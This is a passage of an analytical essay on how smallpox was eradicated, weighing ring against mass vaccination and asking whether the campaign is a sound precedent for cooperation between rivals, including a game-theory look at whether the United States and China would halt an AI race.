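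The new searches began that September and quickly found hidden outbreaks. In the first half of 1968 the teams had discovered only 5% of known cases themselves, but by October they were discovering two-thirds. The average outbreak shrank from about 19 cases in the first half of the year to five in January 1969, though CDC staff admitted that part of this decline might reflect a change in how they defined an outbreak. Reported cases in early 1969 were 88% lower than a year before.

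It is hard to say how much of this was due to ring vaccination. Cases from January to May 1968, before the change, were already 43% lower than in the same months of 1967. Vaccination coverage was approaching 50%, and CDC staff expected immunity that autumn to be the highest in history. Mass vaccination also continued, at a faster weekly rate than before.

Sierra Leone offers clearer evidence. In 1967 it had the world's highest reported rate of smallpox and little immunity from vaccination, and its programme started a year later than most. Donald Hopkins, the CDC doctor there, emphasised outbreak control from the start. Seven of the country's 13 districts were free of smallpox before their mass campaigns were due to begin, and so were the sites of three of its four largest outbreaks. These results are difficult to attribute to mass vaccination, though Sierra Leone's neighbours were also reducing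 smallpox at the time, so fewer cases may have been arriving from abroad.

Nigeria's experience suggests the opposite. Its health officials decided to finish the mass campaign before giving priority to outbreaks, because the civil war might soon cut their teams off from many areas. Reported cases fell from 4,753 in 1967 to 203 in 1969, and after July 1969 the country seemed to be free of smallpox. In March 1970, a 14-year-old girl from the town of Amayo arrived at a hospital in Kaduna with the disease. Investigators found that it had been spreading around Amayo for about a year, in places where vaccination coverage was poor and families hid their sick. One village chief denied knowing of any cases until his granddaughter came out of the house with smallpox lesions.

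Teams searched the area and vaccinated house by house, and the last known case there occurred about three weeks later. The region's last cases followed in May, in Shagamu, north of Lagos. Mass vaccination had almost eliminated smallpox from the region's largest country, but it took an intensive search to find the remaining cases, which more than a year of improved surveillance had missed.

### Indonesia and India

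Three districts in the Indonesian province of West Java provided an unplanned comparison. One used ring vaccination alone, another combined it with mass vaccination, and the third completed mass vaccination before starting ring vaccination. Lane writes that the results convinced Indonesian officials that ring vaccination was better, and that they then helped WHO persuade India. However, he gives no case counts, and the districts were not randomly assigned to the strategies.

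Indian researchers had already found that even in a heavily infected district, no more than 1% of villages had smallpox at any one time. A search could therefore direct vaccinators to a few places, provided that people reported cases. Indian officials offered a reward for each confirmed report and raised it from 25 rupees to 50 and then 100 as smallpox became rarer. Teams in Asia also defined the area around each case more precisely and listed the people in it, which African teams had not done. They tracked how long they took to learn of each patient and to end each outbreak. In Bangladesh, health workers lived in infected villages for nearly two weeks and posted guards outside patients' houses.

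M. I. D. Sharma directed India's programme, which employed more than 250,000 people. Foege advised it on assignment to WHO's regional office. India's last case came in 1975. David Sencer, then the CDC's director, urged Foege to stay for the end, but Foege went home early because he thought his presence would draw attention away from the Indian workers.

### Earlier forms of the method

Foege later became director of the CDC. After he died on 24 January 2026, Devex's *'We continue to follow his light'* credited him with pioneering ring vaccination. Other people had used the main elements of the eradication strategy before Foege, and Henderson and then Arita led WHO's global programme, although the Lasker Foundation says that Foege devised the strategy and directed the programme.

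The World's *Killing a killer disease* (2013) traces Foege's method to British proposals of the 1890s. Zhdanov's 1958 report had already recommended one early form of it, the Leicester system of notification and isolation. Soon after the Second World War, the British doctor C. W. Dixon faced an outbreak in Tripolitania, in what is now Libya, with very little vaccine. He had his workers vaccinate everyone in the tents where they found smallpox, and people in the surrounding tents only if enough vaccine was left. Lane credits Dixon with coining the term "ring vaccination".

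Foege knew of Dixon's work. In 1963 the CDC sent him to New Mexico to examine a child with suspected smallpox, and he read parts of Dixon's textbook on the way. He and local health workers traced and vaccinated the child's contacts before tests showed that she had herpes. He mentions using the book for diagnosis, so it is unclear whether he had read about Tripolitania. But tracing and vaccinating contacts was already the usual response to imported smallpox in countries free of the disease. Ghana's health inspectors were also containing outbreaks by vaccination before the American programme arrived, and WHO's 1966 strategy included plans to vaccinate patients' contacts and neighbours.

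Foege writes that planners had always intended to contain outbreaks once mass vaccination had reduced the number of cases. In eastern Nigeria, he and his colleagues, among them David Thompson and Paul Litchfield, showed that teams could start with containment in a country where smallpox was still common. Researchers in East and West Pakistan were reaching a similar conclusion at about the same time. Foege then spent much of 1967 and 1968 persuading governments to adopt this approach, though they had only recently agreed to mass vaccination.

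### How much each strategy contributed

Fear of a terrorist attack with smallpox revived the argument in 2002, when Kaplan and colleagues published a model in which mass vaccination outperformed ring vaccination. Lane objects that they assumed health workers would find only half of all contacts and patients would infect others before they had symptoms. In the example above, reaching half of contacts leaves 2.6 new infections per case, so the first assumption alone would make the outbreak grow. Lane cites eight other studies with assumptions closer to field experience, in which ring vaccination did better in nearly every scenario. He was not neutral, because he had managed part of the African programme, but his criticism of the assumptions is sound. These models concern future attacks, however, and Lane cites none that estimates how much each strategy contributed to eradication.

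The field reports cannot separate the effect of ring vaccination from that of mass vaccination either. They show that smallpox could disappear from places where most people remained unvaccinated, with the Eastern Region and Sierra Leone as strong examples. They cannot show how long the outbreaks would have lasted without rings, because no one left similar outbreaks alone for comparison. Small outbreaks sometimes end by chance, and of 47 importations into Europe between 1950 and 1971, 13 led to no further cases. A fair test would have compared similar districts using one strategy each. In West and Central Africa the two overlapped almost everywhere, and by the end of 1972 the programme had given 153 million smallpox vaccinations in a region of about 110 million people.

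## The campaign as a model for cooperation between rivals

Most people who cite the smallpox campaign today do so more as an example of rival governments working together than for its vaccination strategy. Since 2020, they have applied that example to covid vaccines, AI summits and the race between the United States and China to build more powerful AI.

### The 2020 Future of Life Award

The Future of Life Institute gave Foege and Zhdanov its annual award on 9 December 2020, 41 years after smallpox was certified eradicated. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded the $100,000 prize. Zhdanov had died in 1987, so his sons accepted his share. *Future Of Life Award 2020* (2020) states that the award honours people who take exceptional measures to protect humanity's future. Earlier winners included Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, two Soviet officers who helped avert nuclear war. Gilgallon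 (2021) wrote in *FLI February 2021 Newsletter* that the institute also hoped to "foster a dialogue about the existential risks we face".

At the time, people drew lessons mostly about covid. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that eradication showed the value of science and international collaboration in fighting disease. Emilia Javorsky of the institute spoke of restoring trust in science and between nations. Max Tegmark, its president, said that biology had eradicated smallpox and banned bioweapons, and so was "a role model for other sciences struggling to help and not harm". He may have had computer science in mind, since the institute also works on AI, but its award page does not mention AI. Soviet work on smallpox as a weapon undermines his pairing of the two achievements.

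George Church, a Harvard geneticist, called the campaign a model for eliminating polio, measles, mumps, rubella and syphilis. Fighting other diseases is the most direct use of the precedent, but even there the record is poor. Governments and health agencies have tried to eradicate seven human diseases and succeeded only with smallpox, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by the health analyst Nellie Bristol for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The polio campaign began in 1988, was due to finish in 2000 and has cost more than $18 billion.

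The institute also simplified the history. It says that the World Health Assembly accepted Zhdanov's proposal in 1959 under resolution WHA11.54, but that resolution dates from 1958 and only ordered a study. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Future of Life Award 2020* (2020), Foege recalled that only three countries had backed eradication at the first vote, and that the Soviet Union and the United States together persuaded WHO in 1964. The two governments did co-sponsor a resolution that year, but the Assembly's committee had already supported the Soviet proposal unanimously in 1958. The superpowers therefore did not need to cooperate to get the goal approved, and the difficulty was getting governments to pay for it.

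### How much difference did Zhdanov make?

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, has called Zhdanov "the best person who ever lived". His argument, from his book *Doing Good Better*, appears at length in *Who has done the most good?*, an online forum discussion. MacAskill does not credit Zhdanov with every life that eradication saved. He thinks that someone else would probably have started a campaign eventually, and he supposes that Zhdanov brought eradication forward by ten years:

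10 years × 1–2 million deaths a year = 10–20 million deaths prevented

The result depends on which deaths a delay would have added. If the whole decline of smallpox had started ten years late, the extra deaths would equal ten times the annual toll at the start. CSIS puts that toll at two million, which gives MacAskill's upper figure of 20 million. But many countries were already reducing smallpox themselves, and China eliminated it without being part of WHO. If Zhdanov only hastened the final stage, when perhaps 500,000 people a year would still have been dying, a ten-year delay would have added five million deaths.

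The figure of ten years is a guess. Chisholm's failed plan of 1953 shows that other people had the idea, but that the idea alone was not enough. By 1962, American officials were looking for a disease to replace malaria as a target, and they might have started a smallpox campaign in the late 1960s without Zhdanov. But they would have had no WHO commitment to build on, and endemic countries would probably have received much less Soviet vaccine before 1967. A ten-year delay is possible, but the evidence fits a shorter one at least as well.

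If the last natural case had come in 1987 instead of 1977, the campaign would have been ending in the middle of the AIDS epidemic, which could have delayed it further. Smallpox vaccine contains a live virus that can kill people with weakened immune systems, and many people in Africa would not have known that they had HIV. Ring vaccination would have exposed fewer of them than mass vaccination, but governments might still have hesitated.

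Even if MacAskill's estimate is right, it does not measure Zhdanov's share of the credit. If the campaign needed both Zhdanov's proposal and Henderson's management, the same people would have died if either man had been missing, so this method credits each man with saving all of them. The estimate also leaves open whether someone else did more good. Other people in the forum discussion proposed Petrov, who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Axios' *The doctors who saved millions of lives by helping eradicate smallpox* called Petrov and Arkhipov "arguably even more consequential" than the two doctors.

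### Vaccines and relations with China

In August 2020, Haynes and Li proposed in *The US cooperated with the Soviets on smallpox* that the American and Chinese disease-control agencies set up task forces to distribute covid vaccines to poorer countries. They acknowledged that the cases differed, since neither country had covid under control and relations between them were deteriorating. They also thought the two governments were unlikely to develop a vaccine together. Even this modest proposal faced two obstacles that the smallpox campaign had not. The superpowers could give smallpox vaccine away because their own populations were already protected, whereas in 2020 both governments wanted covid vaccine for their own people first. Smallpox vaccine was also an old product with few commercial secrets, while Haynes and Li noted Western fears that China would steal intellectual property.

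CSIS published Bristol's study as the first in a series with the Brookings Institution on cooperation between rivals. She gives three reasons why the smallpox campaign worked: WHO gave the superpowers a place to cooperate, eradication served the interests of each, and health experts could work fairly independently of politics. These are reasonable explanations for the years after 1967. But in 1959 WHO already existed, both countries were already paying to guard against imported cases, and their experts already met in Geneva, and the programme still received almost no money for seven years. Bristol's conditions may have been necessary, but they were not sufficient. A series of successful cases also cannot show how often rivals failed to cooperate under similar conditions.

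Chinese scholars have drawn much the same lesson. In *Ethical Dilemmas in Global Vaccine Cooperation and Countermeasures*, Liu, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2022), from a Chinese naval medical university, argue that rivalry between the superpowers harmed the campaign and that agreement among doctors and mid-level officials rescued it. Like Bristol, they recommend more contact between experts from the major powers. They also use the history to criticise Western governments for hoarding and politicising vaccines, so each side can use the precedent to support its own policy.

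Liu and colleagues also discuss the use of force by some vaccinators in India, which admirers of the campaign usually leave out. One WHO worker recalled that teams pulled women and children from under beds and broke down locked doors. They conclude that the campaign struck an acceptable balance between individual freedom and public health, because there was no large-scale resistance and most of the workers were local. But a lack of large-scale resistance does not show that people consented. Anyone who holds up the campaign as a model of cooperation between governments has to consider how those governments treated people who refused.

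Accounts centred on the superpowers also understate what endemic countries paid. These countries spent about $200 million on the campaign, twice the $98 million from international donors, according to the Center for Global Development.

### The precedent in arguments about AI

In a discussion of AI on Sam Harris's podcast on 10 April 2026, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argued that rivals can cooperate on threats to their existence "even under maximum rivalry" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). His examples were the Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan and American and Soviet work on distributing smallpox vaccine.

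The smallpox campaign is good evidence that governments can cooperate during a long rivalry, but weaker evidence that they can do so at its worst moments. The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union was probably at its height during the Berlin and Cuban crises of 1961 and 1962, when American delegates were doing little for eradication, which they saw as a Soviet cause. Cooperation developed from about 1964, when relations had improved, though it continued through the Vietnam War.

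The superpowers gave away vaccine, money and staff to fight smallpox, whereas Harris wants the United States and China to accept limits on their own AI development, including a ban on systems that improve themselves without human involvement. He concedes that this would require trust. Giving aid to other countries cost the superpowers little and did not weaken either against the other, but a limit on AI might weaken one rival against the other.

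Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a more cautious argument in Singh and Cuéllar (2026), *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, an interview published on 16 April. He defended the international AI summits against the criticism that they produce only photo opportunities and promises nobody enforces. He said that smallpox eradication, the reduction of nuclear arsenals and the Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, all took many meetings that seemed to accomplish little before there was a breakthrough.

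This fits the smallpox record well. The 1959 resolution carried almost no money, but it gave Soviet delegates a promise to cite every year until WHO funded the programme. However, the malaria programme also involved years of meetings, and it failed, so slow progress doesn't rule out success but isn't evidence of it either. WHO also had its regular budget, so a vote in 1966 could turn the promise into money. The AI summits have no comparable power, and Cuéllar acknowledges that no arrangement yet ensures that every dangerous model is tested before release.

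Some effective altruists draw a different lesson from how narrowly the campaign succeeded. In an argument that circulated in May 2026, they cite the close budget vote, Henderson's ways around WHO's bureaucracy and Foege's improvisation when he ran short of vaccine. They conclude that people working on AI safety should not assume that someone more senior will make the important decisions. The campaign supports this, since Foege and Henderson both achieved more than their positions would suggest. But these examples leave out the people who took the initiative in the malaria programme and failed.

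Two details in this version are also wrong. It places Foege's improvisation in the Nigerian civil war, but he ran short of vaccine in December 1966 and the war began the following July. It also claims that the 1966 budget would have failed if three delegates had stayed at home. The budget needed two-thirds of the votes cast and passed by 60 to 26. Three supporters could have defeated it by voting against it, but nine would have had to stay away, because each absence also lowered the number of votes required. Even then, Candau could have proposed a smaller sum. The lowest proposal, from France, still included about $1 million for smallpox.

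### Why smallpox made cooperation easier

In *Global Disease Eradication*, the economist Scott Barrett uses game theory to study why eradication campaigns succeed or fail. He assumes that a country eliminates a disease when it immunizes at least 1 − 1/R₀ of its people, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects when no one is immune. Eradication requires every country to reach this share, so the result depends on the country that immunizes the smallest share. Barrett finds that under some conditions there are two stable outcomes. If other countries only control the disease, each country prefers to control it too, because a country that eliminates it must keep vaccinating against imported cases. If all the others eliminate it, each prefers to do the same, because everyone can then stop vaccinating.

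The table illustrates this with two countries. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Eliminating the disease costs a country 3. Eliminating it in both countries is worth 10 to each, and eliminating it in only one is worth 1 to each.

| First country | Second country | Result for the first country |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminates | Eliminates | 7 |
| Only controls | Eliminates | 1 |
| Eliminates | Only controls | −2 |
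| Only controls | Only controls | 0 |

If one country breaks an agreement that the other keeps, it gets 1 instead of 7, so neither gains by breaking it. To cooperate, each needs only enough confidence that the other will do its part. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, a review of economic research, describes this kind of coordination problem as one of the two most likely situations in eradication campaigns.

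The other is harder. When every other country has eliminated a disease, the last one receives few imported cases and may find it cheaper to live with a low level of infection, even though its decision keeps the whole world at risk. Barrett shows that agreeing on the goal is then not enough, and that countries may need a way to enforce it. Ethiopia came close to being such a case. Foege explained on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that Ethiopia's strain of smallpox killed only 1–2% of patients, so its government had less reason than India's to make the disease a priority. Other countries solved the problem without enforcement by supplying resources, including helicopters, to finish the work there.

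The United States and the Soviet Union were in an even easier position than the countries in the table, because they had already eliminated smallpox at home and only had to help others. The United States estimated that routine vaccination cost it about $20 million a year. Even if it had paid the entire $98 million of international aid, it would have recovered the money in about five years, so it could afford to contribute whether or not the Soviet Union did. The Center for Global Development says that the United States now recovers its contributions every 26 days. If American spending was $32 million, as CSIS reports, that implies savings of about $450 million a year. The claim must therefore rest on later prices or a much broader set of costs, but the campaign was a bargain on either estimate.

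This makes the shortage of money harder to explain. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (2007), Barrett calculates that the benefits of eradication exceeded its costs by more than 400 to 1. He writes that, in theory, donors should not have left each other to pay, yet the campaign "very nearly failed". David Leon's Global Policy essay *Smallpox and Global Governance* summarises two of Barrett's explanations: each rich country hoped that another would pay, and no strong domestic lobby pressed governments to contribute. Leon then asks how much harder cooperation must be when countries' interests are further apart.

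### Would rivals stop an AI race?

Competition over AI may be such a case. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on how a race to build AI with general, human-level abilities might affect international stability, particularly between the United States and China. Tristan Harris attributes the race to a fear of being dominated by whoever builds such AI first. If that fear is justified, a country that continues while its rival stops gains a lasting advantage.

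The next table shows how this affects the incentives, again with invented numbers. In the third column, nobody loses control of the AI. In the last, if either country continues, there is a 20% chance of a disaster worth −20 to each country.

| First country | Second country | Result for the first country, no risk | Result with a 20% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | 6 | 6 |
| Continues | Stops | 8 | 2.4 |
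| Stops | Continues | −4 | −7.2 |
| Continues | Continues | −1 | −4.8 |

Without the risk, each country does better by continuing, whether or not the other stops, although both would prefer that both stopped. A promise to stop is then worth little unless each can check that the other is keeping it. Smallpox left rashes and scars that outside investigators could look for. AI development runs on computers that also do ordinary work, so a violation would be much harder for outsiders to detect.

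Tegmark replies that no government wants to lose control to a machine, so each would, out of self-interest, stop its own companies from building uncontrollable AI. Harris similarly says that the United States and China should act from "pure self-interest", since each loses if the other makes a mistake. In the last column, where the risk is 20%, a country whose rival has stopped does better by stopping too, as in the smallpox table. With these numbers, stopping becomes the better choice once the risk passes about 7%.

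But a country that stops alone still does worse than one that continues, because its rival can cause the disaster anyway. Tegmark's argument holds only if each country's own project adds substantially to the danger. If each project had an independent 20% chance of causing disaster, the combined risk would be 36%, and continuing alongside a rival would be worth about −7.8, slightly worse than the −7.2 from stopping alone. Each government would then have reason to stop even without an agreement.

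The disagreement therefore depends largely on what governments believe about the risk. Harris says that AI leaders such as Sam Altman, when asked, put the chance of destroying everything at around 10 to 20%. Yet they continue to build, which suggests that they either expect others to continue if they stop or do not quite believe their own figures. Harris's main proposal is that leaders in both countries should know about the dangers and know that the other side knows too. That would help if both countries already preferred a joint halt, but not if either still believed it could win the race safely.

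Even governments that want a joint halt would need to know that their rival had stopped. This is one reason several writers on AI look to nuclear arms control instead of smallpox. In Russia Matters' *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton cites American and Soviet nuclear agreements as the precedent for cooperation with China. A Hoover Institution working paper on AI and security (2026) also opens with nuclear strategy and the treaties that limited it. Each side could have gained by cheating on those agreements, so they had to find ways to check compliance, first with satellites and later with inspections as well. The smallpox campaign offers little guidance on this because it had no means of detecting the Soviet weapons programme, the one part of the story in which a government stood to gain from secretly keeping the virus.

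The United States and China made their first substantive joint statement on the security risks of AI in November 2024. In it, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Sullivan (2026) recounts in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*.
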